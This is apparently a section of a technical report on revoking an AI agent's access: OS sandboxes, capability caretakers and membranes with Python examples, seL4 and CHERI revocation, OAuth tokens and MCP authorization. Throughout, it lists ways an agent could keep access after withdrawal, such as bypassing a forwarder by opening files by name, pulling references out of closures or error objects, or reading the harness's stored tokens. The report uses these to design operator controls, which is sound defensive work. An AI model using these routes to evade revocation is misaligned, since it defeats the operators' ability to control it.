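In the 2010 design, a call named cap_new made a weaker descriptor from an existing one and left the original unchanged. A program restricting itself therefore also had to close the original, just as adding caveats to a macaroon restricts the holder only if the old macaroon is discarded. The current call reduces the descriptor's rights in place. Existing copies keep their rights, because rights belong to the descriptor and not to the file. If the process duplicated the descriptor at 10:02 or sent a copy to another process, reducing its own descriptor's rights at 10:05 does not reduce the copy's.

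### seccomp: refusing the call

Seccomp, in Linux since 2005, restricts the system calls a process can make. Originally, a process that entered seccomp mode could make only four: read, write, exit and one needed for handling signals. It could still use files it had already opened or received from another process, but it could never leave the mode. Few programs can work with so few calls. Watson and colleagues counted 11,301 lines of code in the seccomp version of the sandbox for Chromium, Google's open-source browser, compared with about 100 in the Capsicum version. The seccomp version needed so much code because a trusted process had to make most system calls for the sandboxed one.

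Programmers now usually give seccomp a small filter program, which the kernel runs before each system call. Because the filter also runs before calls that act on open files, one that blocks writing stops a process from writing through the descriptor it got at 10:00, which Landlock cannot do. The filter does not change the descriptor itself, so if the process can pass it to a process that doesn't have the filter, the descriptor still works there.

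Filters of this kind are hard to get right. Anderson shows one that blocks the system call "open" but allows "openat", which can do the same thing. Similarly, a filter meant to prevent changes to deploy.log would have to refuse "write" and also the calls that write several blocks at once or write at a chosen position. It still could not stop changes through a memory mapping made earlier. Refusing all writing would also block the program's normal output. A filter can check a call's arguments and refuse only writes to descriptor 7, for example, but if the process duplicates that descriptor, the copy has a different number and the filter misses writes to it.

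Nor can seccomp usefully decide by file name. Anderson explains that a path is a series of directions and that another process can move a directory or change a link while the kernel is following them. The file that the filter approved may not be the one that the kernel opens. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw again, and it had already discredited an older generation of sandboxes, including OpenBSD's systrace, which OpenBSD removed in 2016. Capsicum avoids the flaw by enforcing its rule inside the kernel's own path lookup. (Anderson helped design Capsicum, which is worth remembering when his comparison favours it, but the race itself does not depend on whose sandbox is better.)

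### One log file under each restriction

Suppose a process opens deploy.log for reading and writing at 10:00 and restricts itself at 10:05. At 10:10 it tries to write through the descriptor it already holds, then tries to open the log again by name for writing.

| Restriction at 10:05 | Write through the open descriptor | Open the log again for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock, with no rule that allows writing to the log | succeeds | refused |
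| pledge, reduced to "stdio" | succeeds | the kernel kills the process |
| unveil, with the log left out and the list locked | succeeds | refused |
| Capsicum capability mode | succeeds | refused |
| Capability mode, with the descriptor reduced to reading | refused | refused |
| seccomp filter against every call that opens files | succeeds | refused |
| seccomp filter against every call that writes | refused | may succeed, but the process cannot write through the new descriptor |

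In both Capsicum rows, the process could still reopen the log if it held a descriptor for the surrounding directory with the necessary rights, including write. Reducing the rights on the log's own descriptor would then achieve little.

The split is different for connections. In this example, the process opened two sockets at 10:00, one connected to a server and one listening for incoming connections.

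| Restriction at 10:05 | Send over the existing connection | Connect to a new server | Accept a new caller on the old socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock, with TCP connecting and binding denied | succeeds | refused | succeeds |
| pledge, reduced to "stdio" | succeeds | the kernel kills the process | the kernel kills the process |
| Capsicum capability mode | succeeds | refused | succeeds |

Under two of the three, a process may therefore still be receiving new connections hours after an operator tries to cut off its network use.

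BSD systems also have revoke(2), which takes a path and invalidates the descriptors already open on it, whichever process holds them. Most of these restrictions, including Landlock, do the reverse, blocking new openings and sparing existing descriptors. Revoke does not change permissions, so a process that is still allowed to open the path can do so again. To disable both old and new access, an operator would have to change the permissions first and then call revoke. The call is usually used to clear a terminal before the next person logs in, so that a program left behind by the previous user cannot read what the next one types. In keeping with this use, a process restricted by pledge may call revoke only if it has promised both terminal access and reading files, according to the pledge manual. The call is not a dependable way to cut off access to an ordinary file such as deploy.log.

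### Descriptors that arrive from elsewhere

A process can hold a descriptor it never opened, because a child process normally inherits copies of its parent's open descriptors. These stay open when the child launches another program unless they have been marked to close. If a harness has its settings file open and starts a shell command without marking that descriptor, the command may receive a working descriptor for the file, and a Landlock ruleset that denies access to the file won't revoke it. Salaün's example code marks its descriptors to close at launch for this reason.

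Processes can also send each other descriptors over a local socket, which lets a restricted process gain access after its restriction. For example, if a command under Landlock cannot open a file called release-notes, a helper outside the sandbox can open the file and send over the descriptor. The command can then use the descriptor with the rights it had when the helper opened the file, because Landlock limits which files the command can open but not which descriptors it can hold.

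Capsicum relies on this. Its library sets up a socket between a program and its sandbox, through which the program can grant further access while the sandbox runs. The program can reduce each descriptor's rights before sending it. The browser or editor can then open the one file the user picks and pass it to the sandbox. OpenBSD is stricter. It requires separate promises for sending and receiving descriptors, and processes under pledge cannot pass descriptors for directories.

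Revoking access depends on the helper as much as on the sandbox. Tightening the command's own limits at 10:05 does not stop new access if the helper is still answering requests at 10:10.

### Tightening the limits on a coding agent's commands

None of these one-way calls lets an operator restrict another running process. Landlock acts on the thread that makes the call or, with the newer flag, on all threads of its process. FreeBSD's *cap_enter(2)* places the current process in capability mode, and *pledge* restricts only the process that calls it. If a user withdraws an agent's write access, the harness cannot apply a Landlock layer to a compiler it has already started. The compiler would need code to receive the request and restrict itself, which ordinary development tools don't have.

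The harness could instead restrict itself, and every command it started afterwards would inherit the limit. The limit would not affect commands already running. If the user changed their mind, the harness could not lift the limit without restarting, and it might lose access that it needs for its own work.

A more flexible arrangement uses a small launcher for each command. The harness stays outside the sandbox and starts the launcher, which restricts its own process and then runs the agent's command in that same process. The Linux kernel's source code includes a sample launcher for Landlock. Because each command gets its own limits, the next command's ruleset can omit a permission the user has withdrawn, and a later ruleset can include it again if the user restores it. Withdrawing a permission does not affect a command that is already running, such as a development server, or a terminal session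 that the harness keeps open between tool calls.

The systems differ in how well they suit this arrangement, because a coding agent runs compilers, package managers and scripts that weren't written to run in a sandbox. Landlock suits it fairly well, since its rules apply to directories and pass to every program the command launches. Seccomp filters also pass to child processes and can cover operations that Landlock doesn't, such as changing permission bits.

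On OpenBSD, a launcher can use execpromises to limit the kinds of operation a command may perform. But a compiler needs to read and write files, and Anderson points out that the promise for writing covers every file the user may write. The unveil call could narrow this to a project directory, but it stops applying when the launcher starts the compiler, so the two together can't confine an unmodified compiler to one project. Even programs their developers have adapted may need broad promises. The review at isopenbsdsecu.re describes Firefox's as allowing nearly everything.

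Capsicum gives the finest control over what a command holds, but it also requires the most from the command. Programs usually open files by path, which fails in capability mode. Even launching a program normally depends on global names, so Watson and colleagues had to supply a modified program loader. In 2017, Anderson said work was still under way on using Capsicum to restrict programs that weren't written for it.

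An operator who cannot tighten a running command's restrictions can still end the command. The kernel then closes the command's descriptors, including those that Landlock had exempted. FreeBSD makes this easy because a parent process can receive a descriptor for a child when starting it. The kernel terminates the child when the last copy of that descriptor closes. However, if the command had sent its descriptor for deploy.log to another process, that process can keep writing to the file.

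An operator can check what access a process holds before revoking any of it. Watson and colleagues extended procstat, a FreeBSD tool, to list each open descriptor with its remaining rights. Running it on the restricted tcpdump showed that the program could still read from the user's terminal and so might capture key presses. They then limited that descriptor to a single right, which lets the program request information about the file, and left the program able to print its results.

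## How object-capability systems revoke a reference already handed out

Most of the one-way restrictions in Linux, OpenBSD and FreeBSD limit what a process can open next but don't affect the descriptors it already has. To cut off a handle that an agent already holds, an operator needs control over the handle itself, which *object-capability systems* offer a way to get. In these systems, programs consist of objects that send each other messages, and an object can use another only if it holds a reference to it. The reference is a capability, so holding it is enough to use the object. There is no list from which an operator could remove the holder's name, which seems to make access especially hard to take back.

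### The irrevocability objection

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) discuss the widespread belief that nobody can revoke access in a capability system. They quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references. The argument is that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, including whoever created the resource, and that the capability alone is enough to use the resource. The holder would then seem to have access for as long as it likes.

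Miller and colleagues accept both premises but reject the conclusion, because the reference a program holds need not lead straight to the resource. Suppose Alice can use an object called Carol and wants to lend that access to Bob. She keeps her own reference to Carol and creates two small objects, F and R. F passes every message it receives to R, and R passes it to Carol. Alice gives F to Bob and keeps R. To end the loan, she tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still holds F but can no longer use it to reach Carol.

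Revocation also works if Bob has shared his access. He never had a reference to Carol, so he could only give F to his friend Ted, and Ted's copy stops working at the same moment as Bob's. Miller and colleagues credit the scheme to Redell, who described it in 1974, though many later papers overlooked it.

After Alice switches off R, Bob can no longer reach Carol through F, but he still holds his capability to F. Critics could therefore reply that Alice has not revoked a capability, and Miller and colleagues agree. The distinction will not matter to an operator who wants to protect a log file. But the objection holds if Alice gave Bob her direct reference to Carol, because she then has no R to switch off and cannot cut off his access.

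Miller and colleagues suggest that people believe access can't be revoked because they picture capabilities as keys. That would be true of keys, because a door can't carry a key to another door. In an object-capability system, every resource is an object that can hold references to other objects, so Alice can place another object in front of Carol.

Earlier formal analysis made a related mistake. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, it had "proven" capability systems unable to enforce revocation because it considered only the graph of which objects hold references to which. Bob holds F both before and after the switch, so his loss of access to Carol shows only in what F and R do with a message.

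Each forwarder adds a step to every message, and long chains could slow a system down. Karger, who studied capability hardware in the 1980s, proposed storing each chain's destination, and the capability-based operating systems KeyKOS and EROS both do this. Such a system must discard the stored destination whenever someone switches off a forwarder in the chain. Otherwise it relies on an earlier check after the authority has changed, a problem Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

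### A caretaker in a few lines of code

Alice's arrangement is a caretaker, like the forwarder in front of deploy.log. The Python function below makes a caretaker for any object. It returns a forwarder to hand out and a switch to keep for revoking access.

```python
def caretaker(target):
    def forward(method, *args):
        if target is None:
            raise PermissionError("revoked")
        return getattr(target, method)(*args)

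    def switch_off():
        nonlocal target
        target = None

    return forward, switch_off
```

In the following example, a Python list stands in for deploy.log. An operator types the lines one at a time, and the comments show the results.

```python
log = []
agent_log, off = caretaker(log)

agent_log("append", "10:00 build started")    # works
helper_log = agent_log                        # agent passes it on
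off()                                         # 10:05
agent_log("append", "10:10 build finished")   # PermissionError: revoked
helper_log("append", "10:10 tests passed")    # PermissionError: revoked
log.append("10:11 agent removed")             # works for the operator
```

The log ends up with two lines, from 10:00 and 10:11. The operator's own reference does not pass through the forwarder, so the switch does not affect it. Another caretaker made for a backup program would still work, because each caretaker has its own switch. A forwarder could also narrow the agent's access by passing on only "append" and refusing everything else.

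Revocation is permanent in this version because the function discards its reference to the log. A version that kept the reference and changed a flag instead could restore the agent's access later. In both versions, a slow call that passed the test at 10:04 can still finish at 10:06, even if access is revoked in between.

The forwarder has to be the agent's only route to the log. Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for access that a program exercises without choosing which of its rights to use. Their example is opening a Unix file by its path, where access depends on the account the program runs under. A coding agent with a shell under a developer's account could bypass the forwarder and open deploy.log by name.

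Python does not protect the forwarder either, so code in the same process can inspect the function's internals and extract the reference to the log before anyone uses the switch. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) presents E, a programming language he built for combining components that may be malicious. A harness written in an ordinary language could instead run the forwarder in a separate process from the agent's code.

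### When the forwarder returns a direct reference

A caretaker controls the messages that pass through it, but not the objects returned in reply. Suppose the operator gives the agent a caretaker for a whole directory, represented here by a Python dictionary whose "get" method returns the file with a given name.

```python
project = {"deploy.log": log}
agent_dir, off = caretaker(project)

f = agent_dir("get", "deploy.log")    # returns the log itself
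off()                                 # 10:05
agent_dir("get", "deploy.log")        # PermissionError: revoked
f.append("10:10 still writing")       # works
```

When the agent asked the directory for a file, the forwarder passed back the directory's direct reference to the log unchanged. Revoking the agent's access to the directory stops it from getting more files, but it can keep using the log, just as a Unix program can keep using a file it opened before losing permission. This happens even though the agent's access to the directory was revocable from the start.

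Agent tools often return objects this way. A search tool returns document objects, a database tool returns a connection, and a browser tool returns a page that the agent can keep clicking on.

The log's own caretaker has the same weakness if any of the log's methods returns the log. Python lists have such a method, "\_\_iadd\_\_", which adds items to a list and returns it. An agent that called it through the forwarder at 10:00 would receive the list itself and could keep adding lines after 10:05.

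### Membranes

A *membrane* fixes this by wrapping everything that crosses the boundary. When the agent asks the directory for a file, it receives a forwarder for the file, and anything it obtains through that forwarder gets a forwarder too. All of them depend on a single switch. Miller presents membranes as a way to form compartments, with an example he credits to Marc Stiegler. A minimal version in Python looks like this:

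```python
def membrane(root):
    live = True

    def wrap(value):
        if value is None or isinstance(value, (str, int, float)):
            return value                  # plain data passes through
        def forward(method, *args):
            if not live:
                raise PermissionError("revoked")
            return wrap(getattr(value, method)(*args))
        return forward

    def switch_off():
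        nonlocal live
        live = False

    return wrap(root), switch_off
```

The important change is in the last line of "forward", which wraps each result before returning it. The same test now ends differently:

```python
agent_dir, off = membrane(project)

f = agent_dir("get", "deploy.log")     # returns a forwarder for the log
f("append", "10:00 build started")     # works
off()                                  # 10:05
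f("append", "10:10 still writing")     # PermissionError: revoked
```

This version wraps only results, but references can cross in other ways. If the directory had a method that called a function supplied by the agent on every file, that function would receive each file unwrapped. Errors can also carry references. In recent versions of Python, asking an object for a method it lacks raises an error with the object attached, so the agent could get the log itself by misspelling "append". A complete membrane has to wrap arguments, results and errors in both directions.

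The membrane also has to recognise its own forwarders when the agent passes them back in, and replace them with the original objects. Suppose the agent gets a file from one folder and asks another folder to store it. Without this replacement, the second folder would receive the agent's forwarder, which will stop working when the operator uses the switch. The minimal version also makes a new forwarder each time, so an agent that requests the same file twice gets two objects that compare as different. To avoid this, the membrane must keep a table of which forwarder belongs to which object.

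So a membrane adds a step to every call, uses some memory for every object that crosses it, and requires a good deal of careful programming. Its one switch also disables everything the agent obtained through the directory, so an operator who wants to withdraw one file and leave the rest needs a separate switch for that file.

A membrane passes plain data through unchanged, and text or numbers can be enough to give access. For example, if a file object reports its descriptor number, an agent in the same process can use that number to write to the file directly. If a tool prints a token in its output, the agent can present the token to a remote service without going through the membrane.

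Miller and colleagues explain that a system can control how capabilities spread only if it can distinguish them from data. Most capability systems can, but in some, such as Amoeba, a capability is a string of bits, so any program that can send data can send a capability.

A caretaker can still help with such tokens. In *Comparing capability systems*, a 2026 discussion on a capability mailing list that included systems based on random tokens, Alan Karp remarked that caretakers are an option for any capability system. For an agent, the harness would keep the real token and add it to requests the agent sends through a forwarder.

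### Why the forwarder has to come before the grant

All of these designs, like the forwarder in the first deploy.log example, have to be in place before the agent gets access. An operator who has already given the agent a direct reference to the log can't revoke that reference. The operator can either end the agent's process or destroy the log, start a new one and give everybody except the agent a reference to it.

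The person handing out a reference usually can't tell which grants will go wrong, so a cautious harness would put a forwarder in front of every reference. This adds overhead for forwarders that nobody will ever switch off, but it makes it possible to revoke an agent's access to a file if granting it turns out to be a mistake.

An agent can use the same method when it delegates. It puts a second forwarder in front of its own forwarder for the log and gives the second one to a sub-agent. The agent can then cut off the sub-agent without losing its own access, and the operator can cut off both with the original switch. Nobody needs to keep a record of who delegated to whom, because every request from the sub-agent passes through both forwarders. But if the agent hands over its own forwarder instead, it can't separate the sub-agent's access from its own.

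### Revocation by the kernel in seL4

An operating-system kernel can revoke direct references if it tracks the copies. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that leaves services such as file systems to ordinary programs. It manages the tables that hold its capabilities, so it can find and delete every copy.

The seL4 kernel also records where each copy of a capability came from. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) describes two ways to derive a capability. Copy duplicates it, and Mint makes a version that can have fewer rights. The kernel adds each new capability to a *capability derivation tree*. Applying Revoke to a capability deletes everything derived from it, in every program's tables, but leaves the capability itself in place. A server can therefore lend an object to many clients and later become its only user again, without having put a forwarder in front of it.

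The tree is shallower than one might expect, as a chain of three capabilities shows. Suppose a logging service receives requests through an *endpoint*, seL4's channel for messages between programs. The service holds the original capability for the endpoint. It mints one for the agent with a *badge*, a number that arrives with every message and identifies the sender. The agent then gives a helper a copy of its badged capability. Four operations have the following effects:

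| Operation | Service's original | Agent's badged capability | Helper's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke on the service's original | survives | deleted | deleted |
| Revoke on the agent's capability | survives | survives | deleted |
| Revoke on the helper's copy | survives | survives | survives |
| Delete on the agent's capability | survives | deleted | survives |

An operator could easily make the mistake in the last row. Delete removes the capability in only one slot, so using it to cut off the agent would leave the helper with full use of the endpoint.

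Most capabilities, including one for a page of memory, can have only one level of derived capabilities. If the agent holds a copy of a page capability and copies it for a helper, the kernel records the helper's copy as a sibling of the agent's, not as its child. Calling Revoke on the original deletes both copies, but calling it on the agent's copy deletes nothing. Endpoints are an exception, because a badge adds a level to the derivation tree.

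Years ago, a developer asked about this rule on the seL4 mailing list, in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?* The developer wanted programs A, B and C to hold capabilities for the same object, with B able to revoke C's but not those of A's other clients. As far as the developer could tell, seL4 did not allow this, and the March 2026 manual still has the rule. An agent on seL4 therefore can't use Revoke to withdraw a sub-agent's access to an ordinary object, but it could put a forwarder in front of the object, as in the chain of caretakers above. The kernel does allow deeper trees for *untyped memory*, the raw memory from which programs create kernel objects, because a copy of an untyped capability is always a child of the one it was copied from.

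The directory problem also occurs here in a different form. Suppose the agent uses an endpoint to ask a file server for a file, and the server replies with a capability for the page of memory holding the file's contents. The kernel records the page capability as derived from the server's own capability for the page, not from the endpoint. The agent can therefore still read the page after its endpoint capability is revoked. To end all of the agent's access, the server must also revoke the agent's page capability, so it has to keep a record of which pages it has shared.

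The agent may also have a request pending when the operator revokes its access, because a program that sends to an endpoint waits until the receiver is ready. seL4 has a separate operation that cancels outstanding messages with a particular badge.

Revoke can also stop partway if it deletes the thread that called it or the storage that holds the capability it is working on. Grosvenor and Walker advise designing systems so that neither can happen.

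seL4 requires less preparation than a caretaker, but it does require some. The operator has to keep the original capability and give the agent a copy. An operator who moved the original into the agent's table would have no parent from which to revoke.

KasperskyOS keeps a similar tree, but according to Kaspersky's *Revoking handles*, it does not delete revoked handles, and any function that receives one returns an error specific to them. An agent's harness could use this error to explain why a tool had stopped working, whereas a missing capability might look like a bug. The documentation also describes a call that revokes a handle's descendants and deletes the caller's own handle, so it is not equivalent to seL4's Revoke for a program that needs to keep its own access.

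### Searching memory for stale pointers in CHERI

CHERI extends a processor so that each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, is a capability that limits what the program can reach and do. Programs copy pointers constantly, and CHERI has no central table of the copies (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, *PoisonCap*, 2026), so when a program frees a block of memory, old pointers to it could be anywhere. A system called Cornucopia Reloaded holds freed blocks back from reuse until they reach a threshold, typically 25% of the heap (the memory that programs request and free as they run), according to *CHERI-D* (2026). It then sweeps memory for pointers to those blocks. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists the processor's registers, the stack, the heap, global data and kernel memory among the places such a sweep covers. The sweep clears a tag on each stale pointer, and the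 processor refuses to use a pointer without a valid tag. Until the sweep finishes, a program may still be able to use the freed memory through a stale pointer.

In *CHERI-D Reincarnate*, Wang, Woodruff and Moore (2026) measured how much revocation slows programs on a prototype two-core processor. In a benchmark of the SQLite database, Cornucopia Reloaded swept memory 267 times and increased running time by an average of 4.3% across the benchmark's phases and 22.6% in the worst one. In their own design, each pointer carries a small number that must match one stored with the block of memory it points to. Freeing the block changes the stored number, so every old pointer stops working at once. This added 0.7% to running time on average and 2.1% at worst, with a single sweep to recycle used-up numbers. In *FRESCO*, Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues (2026) describe a related design in which the processor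 checks a validity bit in a table before each access. As with a caretaker, one change disables every copy, so the system doesn't have to find the copies first.

### One-way restrictions and revocable references compared

The table below compares these designs with one-way restrictions such as Landlock, pledge and Capsicum. The three middle rows correspond to the first three questions to ask about any revocation.

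| | One-way restriction | Caretaker | Membrane | seL4 Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | the process itself | whoever holds the switch | whoever holds the switch | a program that can manage the slot of the parent capability |
| Can anyone undo it? | not for that process | yes, if the switch keeps the reference; otherwise only with a new grant | yes, if the switch can turn back on | only with a new grant |
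| Can the agent obtain new access? | not where the limit applies, unless a helper sends it a descriptor | not through the forwarder, though other routes stay open | not through the membrane, though other routes stay open | not from the deleted capabilities, though others may still lead there |
| Do handles it holds stop working? | mostly not, though Capsicum can weaken a descriptor and pledge can block some operations | the forwarder does, but direct references obtained through it do not | yes, for every object that the membrane wrapped | yes, if they derive from the parent |
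| Do copies it passed on stop working? | no | yes, for copies of the forwarder | yes, for copies of any wrapped object | yes, if they derive from the parent |
| What must be ready in advance? | code in the program, or a launcher, that applies the limit | the forwarder, before the grant | wrapping of everything that crosses, before the grant | the parent capability, which the operator must keep |

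A harness on an ordinary Linux system can combine the two approaches, because file descriptors behave almost like object capabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that a descriptor can lead to a pipe, which carries data from one process to another, and that the process at the far end can hold its own descriptors. Suppose the harness starts the agent's command under a Landlock ruleset that does not allow writing to deploy.log. The harness gives the command one end of a pipe, reads lines from the other end and adds them to the log.

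At 10:05 the user withdraws the permission, and the harness closes its end of the pipe. The command's next write fails, and so does a write by any other process to which it has passed its end. Landlock stops the command from getting around this by opening the log by name. The harness has to set up the Landlock restriction before the command starts, and it must not let the command inherit a descriptor for the log itself. Miller and colleagues mention that a program can't jump to a chosen position in a pipe. This doesn't matter for adding lines to a log, but a program that edits a file in place would need a forwarder that accepts more kinds of request.

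## Access tokens that stay valid after a permission is withdrawn

Closing a pipe or revoking an seL4 capability works because the operator controls the machine that handles the agent's next request. But agents also use calendars, code repositories and customer databases that other companies run. The agent's harness reaches these services by sending a token over the internet, and the operator cannot delete every copy of that token. A remaining copy can keep working until the service refuses it, which may be minutes or hours after the user withdraws permission.

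### How an agent gets its tokens

Many online services issue such tokens under the OAuth standard. Hardt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the current draft of its next version, describes how a program obtains and renews its access. Suppose a user wants an agent to add lines to a deployment log that a logging service hosts:

1. The harness sends the user's browser to an *authorization server*, which issues tokens for the logging service.
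2. The user logs in there and agrees to let the agent read and write the log. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a temporary code.
3. The harness exchanges the code for an *access token* and, if the authorization server chooses to issue one, a *refresh token*.
4. The harness sends the access token with each request to the logging service, which validates it before answering.
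5. When the access token expires, the harness sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

The harness never learns the user's password. Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one does limited damage. Refresh tokens usually last longer, and the harness sends them only to the authorization server. Some authorization servers extend a refresh token's life each time the harness uses it. In Hardt's example, the refresh token stays valid as long as the harness uses it at least once every seven days. On such a server, an agent that runs every day could keep its access for years after the user approved it once.

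Refresh tokens are particularly useful to agents because, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an agent may keep working long after the user last took part. A refresh token lets the agent obtain new access, while an access token is access it already has. Withdrawing permission may disable the refresh token but leave the access token working.

### Signed tokens and looked-up tokens

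An access token can be a signed statement of who granted the access, which operations it covers and when it expires. The authorization server signs it with a private key. The logging service verifies the signature with the matching public key and decides on its own whether to allow the request. Alternatively, the token can be a random string that refers to a record at the authorization server, and the logging service then has to get the record's contents from that server.

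A service that relies on signatures checks the token at every request, but it checks only what the authorization server signed when it issued the token, whereas the file handler checks the access matrix at every use. If the server issued the token at 10:00 and the user withdraws permission at 10:10, the token doesn't change, and its signature is still valid at 10:30. The authorization server could stop the token by replacing its signing key, but this would also invalidate everyone else's tokens.

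*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with a field called "active" set to true or false. For an active token, the reply may also include details such as the permitted operations and the expiry time. If the authorization server allows tokens to be revoked, it must check whether this one has been revoked before it replies. Services can look up signed tokens in the same way. The logging service might check only the signature when an agent reads the log, but look the token up before letting the agent delete anything.

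When a token is inactive, the authorization server should not give the reason, so the service cannot distinguish an expired token from a revoked one. The harness receives only a refusal from the service and normally responds by trying the refresh token. If the refresh token still works, the agent regains access.

### What revoking a token obliges a server to do

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out how a client, the program that holds the tokens, asks an authorization server to cancel one. Internet standards use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason. Under this standard, an authorization server must support revoking refresh tokens but only should support revoking access tokens. The effect depends on which token the client submits:

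| Token submitted | Does the server support revoking access tokens? | Refresh token | Access tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | yes | stops working | the server should invalidate all those from the same grant |
| Refresh token | no | stops working | keep working until they expire |
| Access token | yes | the server may revoke it, but need not | the submitted one stops working |
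| Access token | no | keeps working | keep working, and the client gets an error |

An operator can easily misread the third row. The access token stops working, but the harness may still have a valid refresh token and can use it to get another access token seconds later. A program that disconnects an agent should therefore submit the refresh token for revocation, or submit both tokens.

The table also covers only what the authorization server does with its own records. A service that relies on signatures never checks those records, so it accepts a revoked access token until the token expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that the authorization server could notify the service directly if revocation has to be immediate, but do not define how. A revocation may also reach some servers later than others, even when they do check the records.

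A success response to a revocation request does not prove that a working token was revoked. The authorization server sends the same success code when it revokes a token and when the client submits an invalid one, because the submitted token does not work in either case. If a clean-up script accidentally cut off the last character of a token, it would report success while the real token still worked.

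The procedure is mainly for clients that no longer need their tokens, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the application. Before revoking a token, the authorization server verifies that it issued the token to the client making the request. An operator who has lost control of an agent's harness therefore needs another way to revoke its tokens, such as the account page where a user can disconnect an application. Lodderstedt and colleagues say their standard is not generally meant as a defence against stolen tokens.

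### How many calls get through

In an illustrative example, an agent receives a 60-minute access token at 10:00 and calls the logging service every 2 seconds. At 10:10 the user withdraws permission, and the authorization server revokes both tokens.

If the service checks only the signature, the access token works until 11:00. That leaves 50 minutes, enough time for 1,500 more calls.

If the service looks the token up but caches each reply for 60 seconds, how long it keeps accepting the token depends on when it last checked. In the worst case it checked just before 10:10, and it accepts the token for almost another minute, or about 30 calls. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment within the 60 seconds, the service accepts about 15 more calls on average. Richer warns of this window and says that highly sensitive services can avoid it by not caching replies.

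A prompter cutoff means more traffic to the authorization server:

| How the service checks | Further calls after the withdrawal, at most | Requests to the authorization server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only, 60-minute token | 1,500 | 1 renewal |
| Signature only, 5-minute token | 150 | 12 renewals |
| Lookup, with replies stored for 60 seconds | 30 | 60 lookups |
| Lookup at every call | none, except a call that has already passed the check | 1,800 lookups |

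All these limits hold only if the refresh token also stops working. If the user's withdrawal disabled only the access token, the harness could get a new one and the agent could keep making calls indefinitely.

The harness can cut the agent off sooner if it acts as a caretaker, adding the token to the agent's requests itself. If it stops doing so at 10:10, the agent's next request through the harness fails, however the service checks tokens. But the token is still valid, so a copy could still be used. For example, a coding agent with a shell might find the file where the harness stores its tokens and call the service directly.

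### Leases and revocation feeds

Cary Gray and David Cheriton studied a similar trade-off in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A *lease* lets a computer use its copy for a fixed time without checking with the server again. Before the server changes a file, it needs approval from every computer with a lease on that file. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease runs out. Longer leases reduce the number of messages but can lengthen this wait.

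The authorization server cannot revoke a signed access token before it expires, but the agent can keep working when the server is unavailable. If the server goes down for ten minutes and agents hold 60-minute tokens issued at evenly spread times, about one in six will need a new token during the outage. With 5-minute tokens, every agent will have stopped within five minutes. If the logging service checks each token with the authorization server on every call, all the agents stop immediately, unless the service accepts tokens it cannot check, including revoked ones.

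An event feed can make revocation faster without a lookup at every call. When the user withdraws permission at 10:10, the authorization server sends each service that accepts the token a message identifying it. The services add the token to a local list and refuse it, even though its signature is still valid. They can delete the entry at 11:00, when the token would have expired. If the message takes four seconds to arrive, the agent makes about two more calls. If it never arrives, the agent can make all 1,500 calls before 11:00, so the server has to track which services received the message and resend it to the others.

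The authorization server may need another system, such as the one a company's employees log in through, to notify it of a problem. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a working draft from the IETF, which publishes many internet standards, proposes a single request for this purpose. The request identifies a user, and the authorization server must then revoke all of that user's active refresh tokens. The draft recommends, but does not require, that the server also invalidate the user's access tokens, so agents may still have access until those expire. The request would also disconnect the user's other applications, which makes it too broad for withdrawing a single agent's access.

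### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client in the harness calls them. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the next release is planned for March 2027, according to the MCP roadmap.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a remote server uses it, the client must send an access token with every HTTP request. The server must validate each token, including checking that it was issued for that server, and refuse any that are invalid or expired.

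Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but gives no maximum lifetime. It also requires authorization servers to *rotate* refresh tokens, replacing them each time they are used, for clients that cannot securely store a secret of their own, such as many desktop applications. Rotation makes a stolen refresh token less useful, but it does not withdraw access from a legitimate agent, because the agent's harness receives each replacement.

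Neither document requires authorization servers to offer revocation or MCP servers to look tokens up. The specification's list of the standards it builds on omits the OAuth standards for revocation and lookup. Developers can still use both, but an MCP server that checks only signatures appears to meet the requirements. An agent using such a server could make all 1,500 calls in the example.

An optional extension lets a company add or revoke access to MCP servers from one administration console. If the company revokes access there, the way the MCP server checks tokens would still determine how soon the change affects an access token that an agent already has.

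An MCP server that passes requests on to another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server, because the specification forbids it to forward the agent's token. If the hosted log sits behind an MCP server, revoking the agent's token stops the agent from calling the MCP server, but the server's own token for the log stays valid. If the server's token is revoked instead, the agent can still call the server, but the server cannot reach the log for it.

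MCP's procedure for adding permissions can also restore one that the user has withdrawn. When a request needs a permission that the token lacks, the client should ask for a new token covering that permission and all those it has requested before. If the user gave the agent read and write access to the log, later reduced it to reading, and the agent then needs permission to search, the client may ask for read, write and search. The authorization server can leave out write access, and the user may get a chance to refuse it, but a user who approves the request without reading it could restore that access.

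These rules apply to remote connections over HTTP. An MCP server that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which may mean an environment variable containing a long-lived key. Deleting the key from the harness's settings does not remove it from a program that is already running, so the operator has to restart the program or cancel the key at the service that accepts it.

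### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to export data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. The tokens came from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which the companies had connected to those accounts. Google's threat intelligence team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

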